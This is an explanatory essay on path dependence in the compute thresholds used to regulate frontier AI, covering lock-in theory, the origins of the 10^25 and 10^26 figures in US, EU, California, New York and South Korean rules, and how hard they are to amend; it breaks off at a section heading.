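# Path Dependence in the Definitions and Thresholds Used to Govern Frontier AI

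## What does it mean for a regulatory threshold to be path dependent?

A regulatory threshold is the value at which a legal duty begins, such as the turnover at which a shop must register for sales tax. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have adopted thresholds to decide which AI models are subject to special safety duties. The best known are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and several US laws use 10^26. Company safety policies rely more on descriptions of dangerous abilities and on test scores.

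Economists and political scientists call a process path dependent when early choices become harder to change over time, so that the outcome depends on history. An AI threshold would be path dependent if a number chosen in 2023 stayed in force because laws and businesses had come to rely on it, whether or not it still covered the right models.

### Target and proxy

The danger from an AI model rises by degrees, with no point at which slightly useful advice on growing a virus becomes dangerous. But a legal duty, such as filing a safety report, either applies to a developer or doesn't, and the developer's lawyers want to know which before the model goes on sale. So a legislature picks a threshold at which the duty begins. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools".

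The target of a rule is what the legislature cares about. For the most capable models, usually called frontier models, the target is dangerous capability, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Nobody can measure that capability directly, so rules use a proxy, something easier to measure that stands in for the target, such as computing power, the developer's revenue, or a test score.

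Suppose a law is meant to cover models that could help a novice make a pathogen, and it applies to every model that took more than 10^25 operations to train. One company spends 2 × 10^25 operations training a translation model on court judgments and parliamentary debates. The law covers this model although it would be almost no help with biology. Another company spends 3 × 10^24 operations training a model on virology papers and laboratory protocols. The law doesn't cover this model, although it gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen. Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would cover the virology model along with a great many harmless ones. Raising it enough to exempt the translation model might also exempt some models that deserve attention. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better proxy than training compute.

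*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field's terms, calls it "governance misspecification" when a legal definition no longer tracks its purpose. This can happen because the drafters misunderstood the technology, or because the technology changed after they wrote the definition. One of the review's examples is the Outer Space Treaty of the late 1960s. Its drafters wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, so they banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could carry nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit.

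According to the same review, lawyers want a definition to cover neither too much nor too little, and to be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Some writers add that a developer should be able to tell in advance, ideally before building a model, whether the definition will apply. These demands conflict. Training compute does very well on precision and advance notice, which partly explains its appeal despite its gaps, but less well on covering the right cases.

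### How to estimate training compute

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. (The similar abbreviation FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second.) Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model.

For language models, engineers commonly estimate it with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

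Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments of the training text. The six is approximately the number of operations per parameter for each token. As a token passes through the model, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backwards to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations.

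Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 10 trillion tokens of text (10^13) would take an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens would take an estimated 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it. Ten thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second would need about 17 days for the smaller run and 35 for the larger.

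The formula is approximate. It omits some of the computation used to relate tokens to one another in long texts, and for models that use only some of their parameters for each token, engineers count only those active parameters. But a developer can do the calculation before renting any chips, whereas a test of dangerous capability requires a model that is at least partly trained.

### From typewriters to politics

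The standard example of path dependence is the QWERTY typewriter keyboard. Paul David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose machine of the 1860s jammed when its metal typebars struck in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the keys to reduce the clashes. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, but at the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival machines with no typebars to jam soon appeared, some with a more sensible arrangement of keys. Yet between 1895 and 1905 their makers also began to offer QWERTY.

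David's explanation centers on touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and which teachers taught on Remington's keyboard from the start. Offices bought the machines that typists already knew, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. David names three conditions behind the lock-in: the parts of the system had to fit together, the system became cheaper for its users as more people joined, and training, once paid for, was hard to undo. Manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, but retraining thousands of typists was expensive, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists.

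Replacing the number in a statutory threshold, such as 10^25 floating-point operations, is a simple edit to the text. If changing the threshold is difficult, the difficulty comes from the compliance routines, official guidance and other laws that repeat the number, and from the votes needed to pass an amendment.

A game shows why early events matter so much. An urn starts with one red and one black ball, and a player repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the next rises from one half to two thirds. Once the urn holds a hundred balls, another draw changes the proportions by less than one percentage point. The proportions eventually settle, but nobody can predict at the start where they will settle. In a stronger version, where a colour's advantage grows without limit as it spreads, one colour eventually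 makes up almost all the balls.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed how sensible choices can together produce a poor result under such conditions. In one example, which the economic historian Douglas Puffert reproduces in an encyclopedia entry, two techniques improve at different rates as more people adopt them.

| Previous adoptions of the technique | 0 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
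|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from technique A | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff from technique B | 4 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first adopter compares 10 for A with 4 for B and chooses A. That adoption makes A slightly better and leaves B unchanged, so the next adopter chooses A too. After 60 adoptions of A, a newcomer compares 16 with 4, although B would by then be worth 22 if everyone had started with it. Each adopter chose the option that was worth more to them at the time.

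Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, makes an earlier version of the argument with an example closer to law. He imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. By chance, more drivers use one side, and soon everyone does. Small incentives for individual drivers would then achieve nothing, since no one gains by switching alone.

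### Harmless persistence and avoidable error

Path dependence does not prove that an outcome is bad. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis complained that writers on the subject confused three claims of very different strength. In first-degree path dependence, an early choice binds later ones but does no harm, because it was as good a choice as any. In the second degree, people chose sensibly given what they knew, but later learned that another option would have served them better. The outcome is regrettable and costly to change, but they could not have avoided it. The third degree is avoidable error, in which people failed to take a better option that was known and feasible, either at the time or later.

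Liebowitz and Margolis illustrate this with the contest between the VHS and Beta videotape formats. If the two were equally good, the victory of VHS did no harm. If Beta had turned out to be better only after VHS had won, buyers would have had reason to regret their choice but could not have been blamed for it. The error would have been avoidable if buyers had known all along that Beta was better, or if everyone now knew that switching was worth the cost but still didn't switch. Liebowitz and Margolis think neither kind of mistake happened, because the larger VHS cassette held more tape and buyers wanted longer recordings.

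They expect avoidable error to be rare in markets, because it occurs only when somebody knows which option is better and fails to profit from that knowledge. The owner of technique B in Arthur's table, for example, could sell it below cost to the first adopters and recover the money later.

The evidence that QWERTY became standard because of its history is much stronger than the evidence that this did significant harm. David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days. As Puffert recounts, Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments were dubious and pointed to ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. Puffert also notes that they never answered David's account of how typing instruction gave QWERTY its lead. Similarly, showing that a compute threshold had an arbitrary origin does not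 show that it does harm.

The political scientist Paul Pierson argues in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that the economists' optimism does not carry over very far to laws. He reserves the term "path dependence" for processes that become harder to leave as people move along them, rather than applying it wherever history matters. Politics has many such processes, and it lacks the correctives that Liebowitz and Margolis rely on. Nobody can patent a better statute, or buy a poor one cheaply and profit by improving it. Voters and officials struggle to tell which part of a complicated policy is failing. Switching causes difficulties now, while the benefits arrive after the next election and go to someone else. Legislators also make rules hard to change on purpose, partly to constrain rivals who may govern next.

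Pierson allows one exception. Governments can order everyone to switch at once, as Britain did when it shifted to metric measures. In his view this works when switching is easy and the main difficulty is getting everyone to do it together. Changing a threshold's compute figure might be such a case. Replacing compute with a different kind of measure would probably be harder, since developers and regulators would have to learn to produce and check the new one.

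### The California Report on early choices

Bommasani and colleagues brought this idea into the debate on AI law. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested their study in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, and the final version came out in June 2025. One of its eight principles is that early design choices by engineers and policymakers can create lasting path dependencies, and that the opportunity to choose well does not last indefinitely.

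The main evidence is the history of the internet. Its first protocols served a small community whose members trusted one another. Researchers were publishing warnings about computer security by 1976. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. The program copied itself out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of those machines within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses persisted as the network became commercial.

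In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, this looks like a claim of avoidable error, since the warnings came early. But Bommasani and colleagues do not estimate what a more secure network would have cost to build, and without that figure it is hard to tell whether the error was avoidable or regrettable but unavoidable. The analogy is also weak because computers on a network must share protocols to communicate, while two governments can set different compute thresholds without stopping anything from working, though developers may have more paperwork.

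The other two main cases are tobacco and energy. Tobacco is the nearer parallel to a legal threshold. Cigarette companies lobbied for a single-line health warning in the 1960s, and weaker federal rules later overrode stronger efforts by the states. In the energy case, oil companies modelled global warming accurately but cast doubt on it in public, which bears more on independent checks than on lock-in. Three shorter examples, pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts, show regulation going well. Two of them are evidence against any general claim that early rules persist, because regulators re-evaluate pesticides as the science develops and building codes change constantly.

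Bommasani and colleagues also treat lock-in as avoidable. They ask policymakers to provide ways to adapt thresholds over time, including by replacing the metric itself.

### A test for entrenchment

This suggests testing any AI threshold by asking whether a legislator starting today, with present knowledge and no existing rule to match, would choose it. If so, its accidental origin is only of historical interest. If not, the next step is to find out what keeps it in place.

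A threshold may survive after a better option appears because the option is new and nobody has amended the rule yet. Changing the rule may also be burdensome, in which case the rule is entrenched. Keeping an entrenched rule can still be the best choice if the burden of replacing it would outweigh the benefits of a better one. Companies that have planned around a stable threshold, for example, lose something when it moves. The old rule's survival is troubling when a better rule is known and worth the burden of switching, but the legislature has no time, firms just below the threshold like it where it is, or each government is waiting for the others.

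The condition "no existing rule to match" matters because a legislator might well copy 10^25 today simply to match the European Union. That is a real reason, but, as in Arthur's island road example, it is one of the things that keep a threshold in place.

The test also has to be applied separately to the number and the unit, because changing the training compute figure may face quite different obstacles from abandoning compute altogether. These rules are young, so there will be little evidence for some time. An attempt to amend a rule, whether it fails or passes easily, is much better evidence of how hard amendment is than two years without an amendment.

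## Where did the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds come from, and how did they spread?

Officials settled on both numbers within six weeks at the end of 2023. On October 30, President Biden signed an executive order that set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and negotiators in Brussels agreed on 10^25 in early December. OpenAI has never published the training compute of GPT-4, the best-known frontier model at the time, but the research group Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10^25 operations. That is twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. The few explanations officials gave for either number refer to GPT-4 or the models then on the market.

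### Executive Order 14110

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, identifies Executive Order 14110 as the first real example of a compute threshold. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. It required developers of "dual-use foundation models" to tell the federal government what they planned to train, how they protected the finished model from theft, and how it performed in red-team tests, where testers try to make the model behave dangerously.

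The order defined these models partly by what they could do. *The AI Executive Order*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, lists conditions that include broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters, and high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. But the order also covered planned training, before there was any performance to test.

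The text in the Federal Register (2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that was in one data center and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

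Chips in a training run achieve well under their theoretical maximum speed. At 40 percent of it, a cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would reach the general model threshold of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The order doesn't include this calculation, and the roughly one-month result may be a coincidence of round numbers. The calculation also doesn't explain why the biological threshold is lower. One plausible reason is that a model trained only on genetic sequences could help a weapons maker after far less training than a model that also has to learn language and many other subjects.

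Officials gave their only explanations of the threshold to journalists. The trade publication CIO Dive quoted a senior administration official whose understanding was that the threshold would "not catch any system currently on the market", and who called it a forward-looking measure for the next generation of models. TIME, cited by Morrison Foerster, carried a similar remark that the administration had set the number to miss current models and capture the next state-of-the-art ones. Both remarks may come from the same briefing, so they can't be counted as independent evidence.

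They explain why the threshold was higher than GPT-4's compute, but not why it was 10^26 rather than 5 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^26, which would also have fit the description. No public account from the drafters explains the choice, though a round power of ten was an obvious choice for a threshold meant to be temporary.

### The AI Act's 10^25

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems mainly by use. Software for screening job applications, for example, was high-risk because of what employers did with it. General-purpose models have no single use, so they fitted this scheme badly. Negotiators eventually gave them a separate category, a change that *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes as a move from "high" to "systemic" risk.

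One of the last disputes in the negotiations was over how strictly to regulate this category. Bloomberg's *Here's how the EU will regulate advanced AI models like ChatGPT* (2023) reports that France and Germany worried that heavy rules would kill off European competitors such as France's Mistral AI and Germany's Aleph Alpha.

The 10^25 threshold appears in the European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), a negotiating text dated December 6. Under the proposal, a model would count as carrying systemic risk if it had "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators would presume that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations had such capabilities, but the developer could argue that its model was an exception. The article containing the threshold gives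 no reason for the number. On December 7, Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) relayed a report that negotiators had provisionally agreed to the rule.

The definition limited the choice of threshold. If high-impact capabilities are those of the best existing models, the presumption has to cover at least some existing models. According to estimates at the time, a threshold of 10^26 would have covered none of them.

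The European Commission explained its choice of 10^25 after the deal, in a question-and-answer page dated December 11, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It said the threshold captured the most advanced models of the day, "namely OpenAI's GPT-4 and likely Google DeepMind's Gemini". It considered extra duties for the developers of such models reasonable because the models could pose systemic risks and their capabilities were not yet understood well enough. It called compute a "first proxy" for capability. The Commission based its justification on uncertainty and did not identify any dangerous ability that appears at 10^25.

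Officials were vaguer at a press conference that Monday. According to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, which relied on another outlet's account, they said the criterion was meant to include important generative models but did not discuss which existing models met it. They also denied writing the rules with particular companies in mind. The question-and-answer page is better evidence of the Commission's reasoning because it is first-hand and specific, but it was written after the bargaining and gives only one party's justification.

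Some negotiators may also have liked a number that only the large American companies exceeded, though the evidence for this is thin. Carme Artigas, the Spanish official who led the talks for the member states, said just after the deal that Mistral would probably escape the strictest rules for the time being. But the reason Bloomberg reported was that the company was still in its research and development phase, not that its models used too little compute.

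Experts disagreed at once about whether 10^25 was too high or too low. The law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) wanted it lower, objecting in a statement on December 9 that only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and one or two other models exceeded it. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Clark (2024), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that the threshold would cover far more companies than its drafters anticipated. He guessed that Mistral's newest model had already passed it.

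Clark's prediction proved right. Hacker's objection accurately described the market of 2023, but that market lasted only a few months. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had counted 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25, from 12 developers, by June 2025. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold by April 2026.

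### Why the numbers differ by a factor of ten

*The Role of Compute Thresholds* notes that the EU and the US set their thresholds for different purposes. The executive order was meant to alert the federal government early to models more powerful than any yet released, while the AI Act imposed duties on the most capable models already for sale and their successors. The US therefore needed a threshold above the compute used to train the best existing model, and the EU needed one below it.

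The different purposes therefore explain which threshold is higher, but they explain the tenfold gap less well, since thresholds of 2 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 could have served the same purposes at the time. Both governments chose whole powers of ten, and 10^25 and 10^26 are the nearest ones below and above GPT-4's training compute.

If drafters had cared mainly about burden, they would have given the AI Act a higher threshold than the executive order. The order mostly required reports, which take little work, so a government could reasonably have asked many companies for them. The Act requires a developer to evaluate its model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

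In money the gap looked large. Clark estimated the cost of each training run on Nvidia's H100, then the newest chip:

- At 40 percent efficiency, one chip performs 8 × 10^14 operations per second, or 2.88 × 10^18 per hour.
- A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 34.7 million chip-hours.
- At $2 per chip-hour that costs about $69 million. An allowance of half as much again for failed runs and bugs brings it to $104 million.
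- A run of 10^25 operations costs a tenth of that, about $10 million.

The estimate depends on low bulk prices and on low-precision arithmetic, which roughly doubles a chip's speed. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the cost of a 10^25 training run at tens of millions of euros. On either estimate, many more companies could afford 10^25 than 10^26. Clark thought that many companies had spent more than $10 million on a single run, but very few had spent $100 million.

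The tenfold gap between the two thresholds amounted to less than two years of growth in training compute. The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds*. At that rate, it increases tenfold in 17 to 20 months. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, 20 months after the December 2023 deal. If the trend held, the leading models would by then use at least ten times as much compute as those of December 2023, and the European threshold would also cover many models behind the leaders.

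### SB 1047 and its veto

California was the first state to take up the federal 10^26 threshold. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, when the executive order was still in force. Beyond reporting, the bill would have required developers of covered models to write and follow a safety protocol and build in a way to shut the model down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the law if their model caused mass casualties or similar harm.

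The bill's final version covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices. In 2024 the two conditions covered almost the same models, as Clark's estimate of $104 million for 10^26 operations suggests. As computing became cheaper, the cost condition would have raised the effective threshold without any vote. If the price per operation had halved, 10^26 operations would have cost about $52 million, and a model would have needed roughly 1.9 × 10^26 operations to be covered. The bill also treated a modified copy of a covered model as a new covered model if the modification took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

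Critics attacked the compute threshold as arbitrary, and some supporters partly agreed. O'Brien's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* quotes one supporter, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Aguirre thought critics could legitimately object that such thresholds don't capture exactly the intended models, but he considered this a poor argument for doing nothing.

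Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, and much of his veto message criticized its use of model size and cost as a proxy for risk. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. Changing the threshold would not have resolved these objections, because they applied to any regulation of models by size.

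Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same 10^26 threshold despite his criticism of compute thresholds. The new law is much milder than the earlier bill. It requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but drops the shutdown requirement and the liability for catastrophic harm. Newsom may have accepted a crude threshold because it now triggered lighter obligations.

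### How 10^26 outlived the executive order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it. The department had been told to rethink the numbers, and its proposal kept 10^26 for models but raised the minimum networking speed in the definition of a large cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second.

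Two other federal rules of the period also used compute thresholds. The Treasury Department's outbound-investment rule restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies. In its proposal, the Treasury asked for comments on 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 as the level above which it would ban an investment, and it settled on 10^25. The Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before the change of president. That rule used 10^26 and placed export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, meaning the learned parameters that their developers keep private. It was based on export-control law, so the revocation did not affect it, but the new administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

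By the summer of 2025, no federal agency was enforcing a rule based on 10^26. Later uses of the threshold were in state law and abroad.

| Date | Instrument | Threshold (operations) | Added conditions | Status | Source of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological-sequence models | Temporary, until Commerce set technical conditions | Trump revoked it in January 2025 | First legal use |
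| Dec 2023 | EU AI Act | 10^25 | Developer may contest the presumption | Adopted June 2024; these duties apply since August 2025 | Negotiating text of December 2023 |
| Feb 2024 | California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Executive order |
| Sept 2024 | Commerce reporting rule (proposed) | 10^26 | None for models | Unfinished when the order fell | Executive order |
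| Oct 2024 | Treasury outbound-investment rule | 10^25 for a ban, 10^24 if biological; 10^23 for notice | Investment in Chinese AI companies | Took effect January 2025 | Order's unit, different numbers |
| Jan 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | 10^26 | Closed-weight models only | Commerce announced its rescission in May 2025 | Same number as the order |
| Sept 2025 | California SB 53 | 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 | Executive order, through SB 1047 |
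| Jan 2026 | South Korea's AI Basic Act decree | 10^26 | Further criteria on technology and risk | In force | Same number, own wording |
| Mar 2026 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | $500 million in revenue | Takes effect January 2027 | SB 53; the 2025 version followed SB 1047 |

South Korea's legislature passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024 and left the compute threshold to a government decree. The ministry that wrote the decree chose 10^26, the same number as in the American order, and that threshold now applies to the Act's safety duties.

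### Familiar wording or independent agreement

The drafters may have taken 10^26 from existing language, or they may have considered the question afresh and found that number reasonable.

The matching numbers are weak evidence of copying, because people who estimate something to the nearest power of ten will often agree by accident. The wording is better evidence. SB 1047 and SB 53 both measure training in "integer or floating-point operations", as the executive order does. Including integers stops a developer from escaping the rule by training with whole-number arithmetic, but the phrase is still distinctive, since the AI Act refers only to floating-point operations. The two California bills are unlikely to have arrived at it independently.

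New York also borrowed its secondary conditions from California. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 combined the 10^26 threshold with a training cost above $100 million, as SB 1047 did. Rijo describes how the amended act of March 2026 instead combines it with annual revenue above $500 million, as SB 53 does. Governor Hochul presented the law as building on California's so that the two states would share a benchmark. Like the drivers on Arthur's island, New York was deliberately matching a rule that companies already had to follow.

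The thresholds may reflect independent agreement, since people with no statute to copy reached similar conclusions. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, proposed a threshold above GPT-4's compute and below what GPT-5 was expected to need. It argued that new dangers would probably appear first in models trained with unprecedented amounts of compute. 10^26 was a sensible threshold for anyone who accepted that argument in 2024.

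SB 53 is the best test of the two explanations. When Wiener drafted SB 1047, matching the executive order had a practical advantage because developers were already tracking 10^26 for the federal government. That advantage was gone by September 2025, when California kept 10^26 in SB 53. By then, the main frontier-model law in force anywhere was the AI Act, so a legislature that wanted to match an existing rule would have chosen 10^25.

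California's SB 53 also kept the American threshold of 10^26, but not its original purpose of covering only future models. In October 2023, no model on the market reached 10^26. By September 2025, some had passed it, including xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10^26. If training compute had continued to grow four- to fivefold a year, a threshold with the original purpose would have been between 1.4 × 10^27 and 2.2 × 10^27. SB 53 instead covers models already for sale, which is closer to the purpose of the European threshold.

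SB 53 did change other parts of the definition, replacing the cost condition with one based on revenue and counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the compute total. The revenue condition also made the exact compute threshold less important, because the heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would have brought few additional companies under those duties, although it would have covered more of these companies' models. Most likely, the exact figure came from earlier texts and legislators had little reason to reconsider a number that seemed acceptable.

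A legislature without its own technical staff has another reason to copy a threshold from an existing law. An article in the Harvard JOLT Digest, a law school publication, argues that a law covering only some models needs clear criteria. An existing number meets that need immediately, whereas the legislature would have to justify a new one.

The Treasury rule shows that drafters could depart from 10^26 when they had a different purpose and invited comments on alternatives. A June 2026 executive order on frontier AI departed much further, setting no compute threshold for the models it covers. The order's text, as annotated by the Washington think tank CNAS (2026), calls for a classified benchmarking process to assess models' cyber capabilities and decide where the threshold lies. The National Security Agency makes the final decision on which models qualify, according to Arnold & Porter's *New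 executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026). An agency that can test models itself has less need to use compute as a proxy for capability, but no state regulator has comparable means.

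## How hard is a compute threshold to change once it is law?

The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without a new law, while California's legislature has to pass a bill to change the state's. Despite this difference, both thresholds were unchanged in late August 2026, at 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California.

### The European route

Article 51 of the AI Act contains both the 10^25 threshold and a delegated power, which is authority from a legislature to change part of a law. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, an August 2026 article, points out that the power explicitly mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for an update. The procedure has four steps:

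1. The Commission consults experts from the member states and adopts a delegated act containing the new number.
2. It sends the act to the European Parliament and to the Council, where the national governments sit.
3. Each has three months to object, and either can extend the period by three more.
4. If neither objects, the new number becomes law.

To block the delegated act, opponents need a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority of governments, so the new threshold takes effect if nobody organizes against it. The AI Act says that the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the Commission decides when it is necessary.

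The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as carrying systemic risk, without changing the threshold. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission may consider, including the model's parameters, training data, energy use, test results and reach, for example whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to such models. A developer whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption that it carries systemic risk. Both routes correct individual errors and so reduce the pressure to change the threshold, but handling models one at a time becomes laborious if dozens of unremarkable ones cross it.

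The Commission does not appear to have used its power to change the threshold. The Center for Data Innovation still listed the European threshold as 10^25 on August 28, 2026, months after experts and EU governments began pressing for an update. Even if the Commission had adopted a new number that day, the objection period would normally have run until late November.

### How California gave up its delegated power

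SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have had a state agency update the definition of a covered model every year, overseen by a new Board of Frontier Models. SB 53 originally included a similar power. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that July, describes a version in which 10^26 was the initial threshold. From January 1, 2027, the state's attorney general would have defined "large developer" by regulation and could have revised the definition every year. If the attorney general missed the deadline, 10^26 would have applied until a regulation replaced it.

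The attorney general could have used this power to raise the threshold as training runs grew, to keep the law focused on well-resourced developers at the frontier. But covering poorer developers, or developers far behind the frontier, would have required a new law. If the attorney general had concluded that those developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk, the most the office could have done was send the legislature a proposal. The power therefore would not have addressed Newsom's complaint about SB 1047, that small specialized models might be as dangerous as large ones.

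Legislators removed the attorney general's power in amendments of September 5, 2025. The committee's analysis for a hearing six days later, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal among several changes meant to address opponents' concerns, but does not name the opponents who objected to the power. The bill also lost its independent audits, which would have started in 2030. Its revenue condition rose from $100 million to $500 million, and its maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to tech industry lobbying.

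In its place the final law has a yearly report. According to the statute, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* reproduces, the Department of Technology must report to the legislature by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, on whether the law's three main definitions need changing: those of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must take five things into account:

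- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules, matching any federal definition as far as the law's purposes allow
- the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies
- how early a developer can tell whether the law will apply, ideally before training starts
- how simple it is to work out who is covered
- whether outsiders can verify the answer

The first criterion favors numbers already in use elsewhere. The third and fourth favor compute over tests of dangerous capability, because a developer can estimate compute before training. The fifth is less favorable to compute, since companies often keep their totals secret. None of the five directly concerns how well a threshold identifies dangerous models, although the department must also keep the definitions in line with scientific literature and technological developments. The committee interpreted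 this task broadly. It expected that more efficient training might let developers reach catastrophic capabilities with less compute, and it thought the department could recommend definitions based on capabilities instead.

The California Department of Technology accepted public comments until the end of May 2026. In August, an entry in the state's public list of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, still showed no filing.

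Once the report arrives, a legislator must introduce a bill, both houses must pass it and the governor must sign it. An ordinary law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. If the training compute of leading models kept growing four- to fivefold a year, a threshold that was right when the report arrived would be four to five times too low by then.

| Rule | Who chooses a new threshold | What happens next | If nobody acts |
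|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Parliament and Council have three to six months to object | An adopted change becomes law |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | State agency, every year | The agency issues a regulation | The old number stays |
| SB 53, July 2025 version | Attorney general, every year | The attorney general issues a regulation | The old number stays |
| SB 53, final version | Legislature, after a yearly report | Both houses vote and the governor signs | The old number stays |

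### Procedure, compliance plans and lobbying

Europe's threshold has the easiest amendment procedure of any in force, and the number of models it covers multiplied within two years, yet it has not changed. This suggests that legal procedure is not the main reason thresholds persist. The delay in Europe must have another cause, perhaps caution, a shortage of staff or a view that designation and rebuttal are enough.

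New York's legislature, by contrast, had not given any agency the power to update the RAISE Act, yet it rewrote the act's definition within nine months of first passing it. The March 2026 amendments replaced the condition on training cost and, as the Center for Data Innovation recounts, stopped covering distilled models, which are smaller models that developers train to imitate larger ones. Legislators left the 10^26 threshold unchanged even though they were already editing the definition, so the difficulty of passing a law can't explain why they kept it.

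Existing compliance plans are a fairly weak obstacle to changing the threshold. In David's history of the typewriter, changing the keyboard would have wasted the skills of thousands of typists. By contrast, little of the work SB 53 requires of a developer depends on the exact number. Anthropic, in a letter of support that the committee reproduced, said the bill would formalize practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. Raising the threshold from 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 would not force Anthropic to redo any of them. A lower threshold would mainly add work for the developers it newly covered.

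A longer-term version of this argument concerns the state more than the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, predicts that California's first choices, including which companies the rules cover, will shape how it manages AI risk for years. This is plausible because officials will build their forms, guidance and expertise around the companies covered first. But the prediction was made in the law's first year, when there was little evidence either way.

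The evidence for lobbying as a cause is stronger, at least on the question of which companies are covered. The September 2025 amendments spared companies with revenues between $100 million and $500 million the heavier duties and left no official able to revise the definition alone. But that same month the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups complained that SB 53 concentrated on large companies, and they did not defend the 10^26 threshold itself. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small developer can build a powerful model. Their remedy would have extended the law to more companies, though the complaint may have been tactical, since they also wanted lower penalties and less reporting.

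### Matching laws, preemption and old bargains

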